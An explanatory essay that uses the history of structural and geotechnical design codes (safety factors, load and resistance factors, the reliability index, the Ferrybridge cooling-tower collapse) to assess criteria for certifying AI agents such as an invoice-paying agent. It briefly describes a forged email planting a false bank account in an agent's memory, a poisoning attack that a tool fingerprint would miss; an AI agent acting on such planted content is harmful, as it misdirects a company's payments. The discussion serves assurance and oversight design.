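# Probabilistic and deterministic safety criteria for certifying AI agents, judged by the history of structural and geotechnical codes

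## What a safety criterion does and what it would certify in an AI agent

A safety criterion is the rule a certifier uses to decide whether something is safe enough. Structural engineers, who design buildings and bridges, and geotechnical engineers, who design foundations and slopes, take their criteria from published design rules called codes. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, largely without a human approving each step. Companies now use agents to screen bank customers or pay bills, and corporate buyers have started to ask vendors for certificates, but makers of agents have no settled equivalent of the engineering codes. A certifier therefore has to choose a criterion before signing a certificate, and engineers have about a century of experience in choosing, defending and replacing theirs.

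### Load, resistance and limit states

A bookshelf fails when its load, the weight it has to carry, exceeds its resistance, the most weight it can bear. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, the engineer Bruce Ellingwood's account of how American building codes changed, starts from the same inequality for whole buildings, where the loads include wind, snow and earthquakes. Load and resistance are both uncertain. Two planks from one tree differ in strength, owners buy more books, and the formula that links a plank's thickness to its strength is only approximate.

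"Fails" also needs a definition. A limit state is a defined condition beyond which a structure has failed in one particular way. *Principles of limit state design*, from the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), has two basic categories. Ultimate limit states concern the maximum load the structure can carry, and are exceeded when the plank snaps or the brackets tear out of the wall. Serviceability limit states concern normal use, and are exceeded when the plank sags so far that the books lean. Unlike a snap, a sag may disappear once the load is removed. For reversible failures like this, the definition of failure is open to choice. It can mean the first sag, a sag that lasts longer than a set time, or more than a set number of sags. Each limit state also needs its own calculation, because a shelf with a strong enough plank can still fall if its screws are too short.

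### Deterministic and probabilistic criteria

Suppose the timber yard rates the plank at 150 kg and the owner expects to put 60 kg of books on it. One possible rule requires the rated strength to be at least twice the expected load. The ratio here is 2.5, so the shelf passes. This rule is a deterministic criterion, a pass/fail rule on fixed quantities that a person can apply without calculating a probability. The required ratio of two is a safety factor, the oldest device in the codes. American designers long used a similar factor for steel. They kept the calculated stress below 60% of the stress at which the metal yields, which implies a factor of 5/3. NIST acknowledges that nobody knew the risk of failure this factor implied. It was a value judgment by the standard's writers, based on past experience.

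A probabilistic criterion requires an estimated probability or rate of failure to stay below a stated limit. Suppose one plank in 100 has a hidden knot that halves its strength to 75 kg, and one owner in 50 stacks more than 75 kg on the shelf. If knots and heavy loads occur independently, about one shelf in 5,000 will break. The design would meet a limit of one in 1,000 but fail a limit of one in 10,000, even though it comfortably passed the deterministic rule.

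Deterministic and probabilistic criteria differ in what the person applying them has to do. A committee may have used probability theory to choose the factor of two, but the carpenter does not need to know that. A code can also contain both kinds of criterion. The Eurocodes, the common European design standards, are based on limit states checked with separate multipliers for loads and strengths, but according to the European Commission's *Eurocodes What are they* (2022) they also allow design by probabilistic methods and design assisted by testing.

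Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, conclude that safety factor rules are decision methods and not criteria of rightness. The ratio of 2.5 gives someone with incomplete data a reasonable way to decide, but it does not make the shelf safe. The same caution applies to the estimate of one in 5,000, which is only as reliable as the yard's figure for knots.

### Three decisions inside one rule

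Whoever sets a safety criterion has to decide how safe is safe enough, what evidence counts, and who checks, though the result often looks like a single number.

How safe is safe enough is a question of value that engineering cannot answer alone. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that no single all-purpose number expresses acceptable risk for a society, because acceptability depends on the available alternatives and on what people believe and care about. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes* includes the consequences of failure, public aversion to it, and the expense of reducing the risk among the factors that should bear on the required level of reliability, so a hay barn and a hospital can face different demands. Fischhoff and colleagues wanted the parties to a dispute to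 separate facts from values, but thought a clean separation often impossible. How far a shelf sags, for example, is a fact, but whether the sag counts as failure depends on who has to look at it.

What counts as evidence is a separate question from how much risk is acceptable. The owner of the shelf could accept the yard's rating or insist on loading a sample plank until it breaks. Two certifiers who agree on the acceptable risk can still reach opposite verdicts because one accepts the rating and the other does not.

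The Eurocode rules depend on who does the checking, which is easy to overlook because the formula has no term for it. The assumptions in UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* include qualified designers, skilled builders and adequate supervision on site. For AI agents, the choice of checker is already contentious. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched a certification scheme called AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the company writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible, while the vendor picks the auditor who collects the other evidence. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the firms they rated. The founders reply that they would bear the losses on a badly certified agent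 themselves. That argument has some force, but only for losses the insurance covers. The scheme is nevertheless gaining standing. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined the company in October 2026 to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

### An agent that pays invoices

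*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent as a compound software system in which one or more AI models operate and take actions in an environment. An agent acts through software tools, such as a web browser or a banking interface, so a certifier has to examine the model together with its tools and instructions. Agents also call for more care than chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents' failures can do greater harm because people have fewer chances to intervene.

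A company might use an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account and sends the money. An accountant has to approve any payment above €5,000. Feng and colleagues rank autonomy in five levels by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest. This agent would be at the fourth level, where the user is an approver. The company could lower the €5,000 limit without changing the model, which illustrates why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

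The engineers' vocabulary partly applies to the agent. Paying someone who is not owed the money resembles an ultimate limit state, since the company may never get it back. Paying a supplier two days late is closer to a serviceability failure. The load is the stream of invoices, including forged and garbled ones, and the resistance is the capacity of the agent and the checks around it to handle them correctly. But while the weight of books and the strength of the plank holding them can both be expressed in kilograms, a forger's skill and an agent's resistance to forgery have no obvious common unit, so any criterion that compares them has to invent one.

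### What the certificate has to state

A certificate is a statement by an accountable party that a named system meets a stated criterion within stated conditions of use. A certificate for the invoice agent might cover version 3.2, with its listed model and four listed tools, when it pays euro invoices of up to €5,000 each from approved suppliers, at a company where an accountant approves anything larger. It would state that, in this use, the agent sends fewer than one payment in 100,000 to a party that is not owed the money. The certificate would lapse after twelve months, or as soon as the model or a tool changed.

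The version comes first because agents change more easily than beams. Application owners often rent their models from other firms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that those firms may update a model without notice, so nobody can be sure the assured configuration is still the one running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate that records the model's provider and version, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's set of tools. The software recomputes the fingerprint while the agent runs and cuts off access if it differs. The fingerprint deliberately excludes the agent's memories and preferences, so it would not detect a false bank account that a forged email had planted in the invoice agent's memory, though this would make the agent much more dangerous. For closed-source tools, the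 fingerprint covers only a public description, so a vendor could change the underlying code without being detected.

The operating domain is the set of tasks, tools, permissions and surroundings for which the agent is certified. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) specifies one for an agent that monitors for money laundering. The agent may flag a transaction, file the two kinds of report that American law requires, or escalate a case to a human, but it may not approve a loan or execute a trade. Surroundings are harder to list than permissions. In the paper's trial at a Vietnamese bank, a screening agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule stripped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Buildings also have operating domains, since the Eurocode rules assume that people will use a structure as its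 designers expected.

A certificate also has to list the harms it covers. Tuan and Sanyal would approve an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated test cases, send one that scores between 80% and 95% to a human for review, and block anything lower. Suppose the invoice agent pays all 20 forged invoices in a set of 400 test cases and handles the other 380 cases correctly. It scores 95% and is approved. The overall score hides the failure the company cares about most, which is why structural engineers check each limit state separately. A certificate may also not cover the agent at all. Many firms hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) disclaim any guarantee that a specific AI system is safe. AIUC-1 does address agents, but Zeltser finds that it leaves "AI agent"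 undefined, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit.

A safety criterion also has a period of validity. Engineers assume a design working life, which determines how severe a storm they plan for and how much fatigue they expect in the material. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that under AIUC-1, testers attack the agent every quarter and reviewers go through the vendor's controls once a year. The length of the period matters partly because it affects exposure, the number of actions a system performs in that time. If an agent misdirects one payment in 100,000, a company that pays 50,000 invoices a year should expect one misdirected payment every two years, and a payment processor that handles five million a year should expect fifty a year.

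### Three tests for a criterion

A criterion can fail its users in three ways, and each suggests a test.

A safety criterion should be auditable, meaning that an outsider with the same inputs reaches the same verdict. The shelf rule meets this requirement because anyone can divide 150 by 60. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act through a user's own accounts, represents certification as a single ceiling on expected risk, but acknowledges that in practice somebody has to translate the ceiling into requirements that others can observe. It suggests checking whether the agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a reviewable record, as well as whether it finishes the task.

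A safety criterion should be robust, meaning that moderate model error does not turn a dangerous system into a pass. The estimate that the shelf breaks once in 5,000 cases is correct only if knots and heavy loads are unrelated. If knotted planks are the cheap ones, and a quarter of the people who buy them overload their shelves, the true rate is one in 400, and a limit of one in 1,000 has passed a design it should have rejected. The twofold rule handles knots better, because even at half strength the plank holds the expected 60 kg, but it offers no protection against a child who uses the shelf as a ladder.

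A safety criterion should also be suitable, meaning that its inputs can be obtained for an agent. Tuan and Sanyal require test cases that touch at least 95% of the regulations that apply to the agent. This requirement is clear, but nobody can yet supply such test cases. In their own pilot, the best method of generating them reached 48% on average.

Fischhoff and colleagues list seven objectives for methods of judging risk. Two of them, openness to evaluation and practicality, closely resemble auditability and suitability. Another is political acceptability, which a criterion could lack even if it met all three tests here.

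### Why building codes, and where the comparison is weakest

Unlike most industries, structural engineering can seldom test its products until they break, because a typical project is too large and is the only one of its kind. Structural engineers therefore rely on calculation far more than on testing, as NIST explains, and their codes largely record how to reach a defensible verdict about something nobody has seen fail. Certifiers of AI agents face a similar problem for a different reason. They can run an agent through thousands of simulated invoices at little cost, but Bengio and colleagues caution that its behaviour in use is difficult to predict from tests before deployment. The test cases cannot include, for example, a forger who first appears next month, so the certifier has to reason from what the tests showed to what they could not include.

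The main difference is that code writers had decades of experience with broadly similar buildings, most of which stood, and the few collapses were public and thoroughly investigated. Official work on standards for agents is recent, and ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) dates the American effort to February 2026. According to NIST, setting safety by judgment works well only while a technology is stable or changes slowly. Agents change within months, which seems to favour the probabilistic approach, but that approach also relied on past experience. Code writers needed statistics on loads and strengths, and a target for the acceptable probability of failure. NIST lists three sources for that target: designs that history has shown to be acceptable, professional consensus, and the decision of a legislature or regulator. There are hardly any such proven designs yet for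 an agent that pays invoices.

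## One safety factor, then separate factors for load and resistance

Until the 1960s, structural codes used a single safety factor, a method called allowable stress design. Code writers then moved to load and resistance factor design, which has one multiplier for each kind of load and another for strength. Both are deterministic criteria, so a designer needs only a table of numbers and some arithmetic. The two methods often lead to similar beams, but some structures meet one criterion and not the other.

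### Allowable stress design

Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. Steel springs back after a small stress, but above a level called the yield stress it stays deformed. In allowable stress design, the designer calculates the stress that each load specified by the code causes in a beam, then adds up the stresses. The total must not exceed the allowable stress, which is the yield stress divided by the safety factor. This calculation assumes that the beam springs back from any stress short of failure, but NIST points out that structures seldom behave this way.

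The factor of 5/3 for steel was one of several. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a report from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), gives examples from American codes. The allowable stress was 66% of the yield strength for some steel beams and 50% for the steel bars inside concrete. For timber it was only 20 to 25% of the strength of small, flawless samples. These percentages correspond to safety factors of about 1.5, 2, and 4 to 5, and they reflected the profession's feeling about how much each material varies. The single factor therefore roughly allowed for uncertain resistance, but it was the same for predictable and unpredictable loads.

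With a safety factor of 5/3, a steel beam whose loads add up to 100 units needs a resistance of 167. The required resistance is the same whether most of the load is the weight of a concrete floor or a crowd that may or may not be present.

### Load and resistance factor design

The newer method requires that

φR ≥ Σγ·Q

Q is the effect of one load at its characteristic value, the deliberately cautious figure in the code. For snow, the American standard used the load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. The designer multiplies each Q by a load factor γ (gamma), which is usually above one, and adds up the results (Σ). R is the calculated resistance. The resistance factor φ (phi) is at most one, and allows for weak material, poor workmanship and inaccurate formulas. *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (Galambos, 1981) describes a draft steel code in which φ was 0.85 for beams but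 0.75 for columns, because theory predicts the strength of beams more accurately.

Engineers call the weight of the structure itself the dead load, and the weight of people, furniture and goods the live load. The 1980 report proposed factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, derived from reliability targets. With those factors and a φ of 0.9, which the American concrete code used for bending, the strength required of the beam with a total load of 100 depends on how much of that load is dead and how much is live.

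| Dead load / live load | Resistance needed with a factor of 5/3 | Resistance needed with separate factors |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 167 | (1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20) / 0.9 = 142 |
| 50 / 50 | 167 | (1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50) / 0.9 = 156 |
| 20 / 80 | 167 | (1.2 × 20 + 1.6 × 80) / 0.9 = 169 |

The difference makes sense because a designer can calculate the weight of a floor from its dimensions, but can only guess at the heaviest crowd it will ever hold. Galambos reports that the typical deviation from the average is 10% for dead load and 25% for the largest live load in 50 years. If the two vary independently, the total load typically differs from its average by about 10 units on the 80/20 beam and about 20 on the 20/80 beam. The 20/80 beam therefore needs more reserve strength, but allowable stress design gives both beams the same reserve, so the 80/20 beam is safer and may waste steel. The National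 Bureau of Standards makes the same point with two concrete roofs under the same snow, where the heavier roof is less likely to fail.

According to Galambos, several codes had separate factors for load and resistance by the early 1960s, with values that their writers had picked by intuition rather than derived from probability theory. Pierce (2015), in *The Evolution of Structural Design Specifications in the United States*, traces the change partly to the two world wars, which left European engineers with many buildings and bridges to replace and little material to do it with. American concrete designers switched to separate factors quickly after a new edition of their code in 1963. The first such code for American steel buildings followed in 1986, and the one for highway bridges in 1994.

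Separate factors also don't always save material. Galambos designed the same two-span floor beam by three methods. Allowable stress design led to a beam weighing 92 kg per metre, and load and resistance factor design led to one weighing 74 kg per metre. But an older method, with a single factor of 1.7 on every load, also led to the 74 kg beam. Like the newest method, it counted the reserve strength a continuous steel beam still has after it first yields. The saving on this beam came from a better description of how it fails, and splitting the factor contributed almost nothing.

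### Several loads at once

A designer also has to decide whether the largest crowd and the worst storm will arrive together. In allowable stress design, designers traditionally added up all the loads and multiplied the sum by 0.75, because the two are unlikely to coincide. Ellingwood, in *A Comparison of General Design and Load Requirements in Building Codes* (1999), objects that this also reduces the dead load, the building's own weight, which does not change in a storm. If a beam carries 60 units of dead load, 20 of live load and 20 of wind, the factor reduces the total from 100 to 75, and 15 of the 25 units removed are dead load.

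Ellingwood reports that the worst total nearly always occurs when one variable load is at its maximum and the others are near their everyday levels. The 1980 report therefore listed six combinations for the designer to check. Two of them are 1.2D + 1.6L and 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L, where D is dead load, L is live load and W is wind load. For the beam above, these two come to 104 and 108, so the designer sizes it for the larger load, 108.

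### When one load opposes another

Concrete withstands squeezing (compression) much better than pulling (tension), so designers put steel bars in it wherever they expect tension. Suppose a concrete wall's weight puts 100 units of compression on its base, and wind pushing on the wall puts 90 units of tension on the windward edge of the base. The net stress on that edge is 10 units of compression, so a designer who checks only the net stress will conclude that the edge needs no steel. But if the wind pushes 20% harder than expected, the tension from the wind rises to 108 units, and the edge is left with 8 units of net tension and no steel to carry it.

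The error is in subtracting one load from the other before allowing for the uncertainty in each. A larger safety factor would not have helped, because ten units of compression multiplied by 5/3, or even by ten, is still compression.

The last of the six combinations, 0.9D − 1.3W, covers this case. It multiplies the dead load by less than one because the weight here helps hold the wall down, so it is cautious to assume slightly less of it. This gives 0.9 × 100 − 1.3 × 90 = −27. The minus sign means tension, so the designer has to provide steel for 27 units, or 30 after dividing by a φ of 0.9.

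The same thing can happen when the designer does expect some tension. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, the wind causes a tension of 500 pounds per square inch and the dead load a compression of 400. The net tension is 100 and the material can bear 200, which gives an apparent safety factor of two. But if the wind load rises by a fifth, the tension it causes rises to 600 and the net tension reaches 200, the most the material can bear.

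### The Ferrybridge cooling towers

On 1 November 1965, high winds brought down three of the eight cooling towers at Ferrybridge C, a power station under construction in Yorkshire. Each tower was a concrete shell 114 metres high and about 13 centimetres thick. The National Bureau of Standards notes that engineers have attributed the collapse to opposing loads. This explanation fits the mechanics, because wind tends to lift the windward side of a tower while the weight of the concrete holds it down, and the vertical steel carries only the difference.

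The official inquiry also blamed the design. Clarke (2013), in *'High Merit'*, a history of English power stations, reports that the investigators found weaknesses in the towers' specification. The electricity board's guidelines had underestimated the steel needed to resist severe winds, and the investigators thought it unwise to rely on a single layer of it. In May 1966 a minister told the House of Lords that faulty materials or workmanship were unlikely to be the main causes (Hansard, 1966). The interim advice was to make the concrete much thicker all the way up, which would add weight as well as strength.

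Opposing loads are only part of the explanation, because the design wind load was also too low. According to Grace's Guide's *Ferrybridge C Power Station*, the designers used the average wind speed over one minute and neglected shorter gusts. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a gust only 10% faster than the average exerts 21% more pressure, which would have been enough to cause tension in the wall above. The position of the towers also mattered, because they stood close together. *Wind Loading on Cooling Towers* (1980), a wind-tunnel study that tested model towers within a model of the whole site, found that the stresses in such shells are sensitive to how the wind load is distributed over them.

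Opposing loads made the towers vulnerable to an error in the wind load but did not cause the error. Designing for the combination 0.9D − 1.3W would have put more steel in the shells. It is less clear that this would have saved them, because a factor of 1.3 on wind load covers a wind speed only 14% higher than the designer assumed.

The towers also had a long line of successful predecessors. The first British towers of this kind were built in Liverpool in 1924, following a Dutch design, and the largest of the early ones was 66 metres high. In May 1966 the minister described the Ferrybridge design as "merely a prolongation upwards" of a type that had worked very well elsewhere. Clarke quotes Bill Hannah, an engineer at the electricity board and secretary to the investigation, who was horrified to learn that the specification "had just evolved from a 1920s Dutch development" and that nobody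 had been designing the towers from scratch.

Testing had not filled the gap. Two weeks after the collapse, a government spokesman answered concern that tests had gone up to only 63 mph by citing successful tests on other towers, one of them 107 metres high (Hansard, 1965). Grace's Guide puts the wind on the day at 85 mph, which would exert about 80% more pressure than a 63 mph wind.

The investigators then found towers elsewhere in the country that were much weaker than the three that fell, but were still standing because no strong enough wind had yet hit them. By November 1966, according to a written answer in Hansard (1966), engineers were examining every tower at least 76 metres high, at about 31 power stations, and the authorities had restricted work near the towers in strong winds.

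### When experience is enough

The single factor nevertheless had advantages. Designers knew the method well and could apply it quickly. It also kept stresses low in everyday use, which meant small deflections and narrow cracks, so a beam that passed the strength check seldom sagged or shook enough to bother anyone. The National Bureau of Standards considers this generally true of the materials and structures in use before 1950. Stronger steel and concrete then made lighter structures possible. These could be strong enough and still sag too much, so designers increasingly had to check for sagging separately.

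Pierce, a practising bridge engineer, thinks that the old method served well despite its known weaknesses and that its replacement has become too elaborate. Most structures are still fairly small, but load combinations have multiplied until designing one without software is impractical. Less experienced designers find it harder to judge whether a result makes sense. This is a serious objection to a criterion that outsiders are supposed to be able to check. Any outsider can follow the arithmetic of 0.9D − 1.3W, but far fewer can tell whether a program has checked every combination that matters. American steel designers could keep using the old method, since the 2005 edition of their code combined both methods in one document.

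In his account for NIST, Ellingwood explains why the profession moved on anyway. Judgment works while technology changes slowly, but failures occur when engineers become overconfident or builders go beyond what anyone properly understands. In the late 1960s and 1970s, investigators from the National Bureau of Standards studied the damage from several disasters, including Hurricane Camille in 1969 and the San Fernando earthquake in 1971, and found that the safety rules in the codes were deficient. Ellingwood argues that new technology, faster change in design and construction, and higher public expectations have since made trial and error hard to defend, because the consequences of an error can be too severe.

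Ellingwood led the project that produced the 1980 report, so this is partly an advocate's history. Ferrybridge supports the diagnosis, since 40 years of successful towers had not revealed that the specification was unsafe. It gives weaker support to separate factors as the remedy, because they correct how a designer combines loads but not a wrong estimate of the wind.

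## The reliability index and the failure probability behind it

The American load factors of 1.2 and 1.6 came from targets for the reliability index, written β. The index measures how many standard deviations separate a structure's expected state from failure. Engineers can convert it into a probability of failure, but the conversion relies on assumptions about very weak materials and very heavy loads that they seldom have enough data to check.

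### Deriving the index

Suppose a type of beam has an average resistance of 240 and carries an average load of 100. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how far a quantity typically differs from its average, μ (mu). If the standard deviation is 20% of the average for resistance and 15% for load, then σR is 48 and σQ is 15.

A beam fails when its margin, R − Q, drops below zero. The average margin is 240 − 100 = 140. If resistance and load are independent, an unusually weak beam will seldom meet an unusually heavy load, so the standard deviation of the margin is less than the sum of 48 and 15. The squares add up instead, which gives √(48² + 15²), or about 50. The reliability index is the average margin divided by its standard deviation:

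β = (μR − μQ) / √(σR² + σQ²)

For this beam β is about 2.8, so the margin has to fall 2.8 standard deviations below its average before the beam fails.

To turn β into a probability, engineers must assume how resistance and load are distributed. The simplest assumption is that both follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The margin is then also normally distributed, and the failure probability is the chance that it falls more than β standard deviations below its average. Engineers write this chance as Φ(−β), which any spreadsheet can calculate. For the beam it is 0.27%, or about 1 in 370. Other values, including several that code writers have used, convert as follows.

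| β | Failure probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 4% | 1 in 25 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 1 in 160 |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 1 in 740 |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | 1 in 14,000 |

The higher β is, the smaller the increase needed to cut the failure probability tenfold. In the conversion table of JCSS's *Annex C*, going from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes an increase of 0.8 in β, but going from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million takes only 0.5. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, gives 10 to the power −β as an approximation good enough for a first impression when β is between 1 and 4. The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) mark the same formula as wrong. For a β of 3, it gives 0.1% instead of the correct 0.13%, which is close enough for informal use, but for a β of 5.4 it overstates the probability more than a hundredfold.

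Both numbers also depend on the period of time they cover. If the risk of failure is the same each year and independent of other years, a β of 3.8 over 50 years is equivalent to a β of about 4.7 for a single year. Two engineers who agree about a beam's safety can therefore quote different indices for it if they use different periods.

### One safety factor at three levels of risk

The beam's safety factor is 2.4 when calculated as average resistance divided by average load. Variability in the resistance or load changes β but not this factor.

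| Variation in resistance | Variation in load | Safety factor | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.4 | 5.4 | 1 in 28 million |
| 20% | 15% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1 in 370 |
| 30% | 20% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1 in 33 |

Although these beams are invented, the effect is real. In a comparison by the geotechnical engineer Gordon Fenton and colleagues, the failure probability varied 400-fold for the same factor of 2.4.

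The table uses averages, which is a little unfair to the codes, because they use cautious characteristic values. If the designer uses the strength that 95% of beams exceed and the load that only 5% of loads exceed, the ratio is 1.7 for the first beam, 1.3 for the second and 0.9 for the third, which a designer would reject. Characteristic values therefore partly account for variation, as a reliability index does, provided that somebody has measured it.

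### Cornell's index and its fault

Der Kiureghian's *Structural and System Reliability* traces the use of probability in setting safety factors to Max Mayer in 1926 and Alfred Freudenthal in the 1940s. But engineers seldom knew the full distribution of a load or a strength, according to the National Bureau of Standards, and sometimes they could state only its average and standard deviation with any confidence. Even with complete data, the exact probability of failure was usually impractical to calculate when a limit state involved many variables.

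The engineer Allin Cornell avoided this problem with an index that requires only averages and standard deviations. *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969) set out a framework for codes based on probability and introduced the index, β = (μR − μQ)/√(σR² + σQ²). For a more complicated limit state, the analyst writes a function g that is negative whenever the structure fails. The analyst then calculates g with every variable at its average, estimates the standard deviation of g from its slope at that point, and divides the value of g by that standard deviation.

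The result depends on how the analyst writes g. A beam fails when R − Q is negative, and the logarithm of R/Q and 1 − Q/R are negative in exactly the same cases. For an average resistance of 30 and an average load of 20, Haukaas (2024), in *Invariance Problem*, gets a β of 1.15 from the difference, 0.92 from the logarithm and 1.13 from the last form. The first two correspond to failure probabilities of 12% and 18%. Both describe the same structure, so at least one must be wrong.

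The fault affects realistic cases too. The National Bureau of Standards gives the example of a steel beam whose average strength is 1.8 times a known load. Cornell's method gives an index of 3.97 if the analyst compares the load with the beam's strength, and 4.28 if the analyst compares the stress in the beam with the stress at which steel yields. Converted in the usual way, these indices give failure probabilities of about 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 107,000. An early proposal for a probability-based code used the difference form, while the developers of the American criteria for steel used the logarithmic form, so their indices could not safely be compared.

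### The shortest distance to failure

The three forms of g give different reliability indices because Cornell's method uses the slope of g at the average load and resistance, which are usually some way from failure. The difference, the logarithm and the ratio curve differently there, and they are equivalent only on the boundary where load equals resistance.

Hasofer and Lind (1974), in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*, therefore measured the distance to the boundary itself. Their method expresses each variable as a number of standard deviations from its average. For the beam with an average resistance of 240, r = (R − 240)/48 and q = (Q − 100)/15. On a graph of r against q, the expected state of the beam is at the origin, and the states in which load equals resistance form a line. β is the shortest distance from the origin to that line. Rewriting g does not move the line, so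 it does not change β.

For the beam, the line is 48r − 15q + 140 = 0, and its distance from the origin is 140/√(48² + 15²), or 2.8 again, because Cornell's formula is exact when g is a simple difference. The new method also finds the nearest point on the line, r = −2.7 and q = 0.8, where the resistance and the load are both about 112. If this beam fails, the most likely cause is a very low resistance combined with a slightly high load.

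Der Kiureghian recounts that Ang and Cornell published a fully developed version of the older method in 1974 and admitted in the closing discussion that the method's results depended on the formulation. Hasofer and Lind had published the solution to this problem four months earlier.

### The first-order reliability method

Engineers later extended this geometry to variables that do not follow a bell curve. The resulting first-order reliability method has five steps.

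1. The analyst chooses one limit state and a period of time, and writes g in terms of basic variables such as yield stress, dimensions and loads.
2. The analyst gives each variable an average, a standard deviation and a type of distribution.
3. A program converts each variable into a standard normal one, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, by matching probabilities. A snow load with a 1% chance of being exceeded becomes 2.33, because a standard normal variable has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.33.
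4. The program searches for the point on the failure boundary nearest to the origin, called the design point. It starts from a guess, uses the slope of g to make a better one, and repeats this until the answer settles. The National Bureau of Standards normally needed no more than five rounds.
5. β is the distance to the design point. The program treats the boundary as flat there, which is the "first-order" approximation, and reports Φ(−β) as the probability of failure.

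The direction of the design point also shows how much each variable contributes to the variance in the margin. For the beam above, uncertainty about resistance accounts for 91% of that variance and uncertainty about load for 9%. The designer would therefore learn more from testing more beams than from weighing more loads.

According to Vrouwenvelder, the search can go wrong in three ways. It may never settle on a point, it may settle on one that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest of all, or the boundary may curve so sharply that treating it as flat gives a poor estimate. The analyst will notice the first problem but may miss the other two. One check is to simulate many beams with random strengths and loads and count the failures. This is slow when failures are rare. At a failure probability of 0.007%, it takes about 1.4 million simulated beams to produce 100 failures.

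JCSS's *Reliability* allows the calculation to overestimate β by up to 5% of the target. Even an error of about this size can double the probability of failure. If the calculated β is 3.8 and the true value is 3.6, the real probability is about twice the calculated one.

The β for one limit state is also a poor guide to the reliability of a whole structure. Suppose a frame can collapse in any of ten ways, each with a β of 3.0. The probability of collapse is 0.13% if all ten always occur together, but ten times that if they never coincide, in which case the β of the frame is only 2.2. JCSS acknowledges that structural design concentrates on single components, though the failure of the whole system usually has the most serious consequences.

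Analysts can include some model error in the calculation. They compare the strengths a formula predicts with those measured in tests or calculated with more detailed models, and treat the ratio as one more uncertain variable. If the formula for the beam's strength is uncertain by 15%, the total variation in resistance rises from 20% to 25%, β drops from 2.8 to 2.3, and the probability of failure rises from 0.27% to 1.2%. But an extra variable in g can only represent errors in failure modes that the analyst has thought of.

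### Dependence on the assumed tails

Hasofer and Lind's method leaves the analyst to choose the type of distribution, and the choice can matter more than the fault they removed. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so it allows a tiny chance of a beam with negative strength. Many engineers prefer the lognormal distribution for strengths. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, and it never drops below zero. If resistance and load are both lognormal, and V stands for the variation of each as a fraction of its average, the index is approximately

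β = ln(μR/μQ) / √(VR² + VQ²)

For the beam with variations of 20% and 15%, β is 0.875/0.25, or 3.5, and the probability of failure is about 0.00023. With normal distributions, β was 2.8 and the probability of failure was 0.0027, nearly twelve times higher, although the averages and standard deviations are the same in both calculations.

It would be hard to tell from ordinary test results which distribution is right. One beam in 20 has a strength below 161 if the distribution is normal, and below 170 if it is lognormal. A few dozen tests are too few to distinguish these values reliably. The distributions differ much more further out in the lower tail. The chance that a beam is too weak to carry even the average load of 100 is about 1 in 560 with a normal distribution and about 1 in 130,000 with a lognormal one. Almost all failures come from this region, but a laboratory that tests 50 beams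 will probably not find any that weak.

The steel beam from the National Bureau of Standards shows the same effect. Hasofer and Lind's method gives it a β of 5.14, compared with 3.97 and 4.28 from Cornell's, but most of the increase comes from the assumed distribution rather than the better geometry. The calculation that gives 5.14 assumes a lognormal yield stress. With a normal yield stress and otherwise identical figures, β is about 4.3.

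### Standardised distributions

JCSS's *Annex D* says that determining the type of distribution would take unrealistic amounts of data, even though the results may be very sensitive to it. The model code therefore supplies standard distributions for loads and material properties, and analysts must use these types to calculate the probability of failure. They may use another type only in special situations, and only after testing it against a representative set of observations. If an analyst has to make a new choice between types that fit the data equally well, JCSS recommends the one that gives the lower reliability.

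Standardisation makes auditing easier, because two engineers with the same beam now reach the same β and a checker can reproduce it. But the shape of the standard distribution's tail is still an assumption. If the true distribution of strength has a fatter lower tail, every engineer who follows the rule will underestimate the risk, and comparing their results will not expose the error.

Even the ranking of two designs can depend on the committee's choice of distributions. Suppose a second type of beam carries the same load but has an average resistance of only 180, with a variation of 10%. If all the distributions are normal, the second beam is safer, with a β of 3.4 against 2.8 for the first. If they are all lognormal, the first beam is safer, with 3.5 against 3.3. A standard rule ensures that everyone ranks the beams in the same order, but that order may still be wrong.

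### What a notional probability means

The National Bureau of Standards calls a probability calculated from β "notional" when nobody knows the exact distributions. Engineers can use such a probability to help compare designs, but not to predict what fraction of them will fail.

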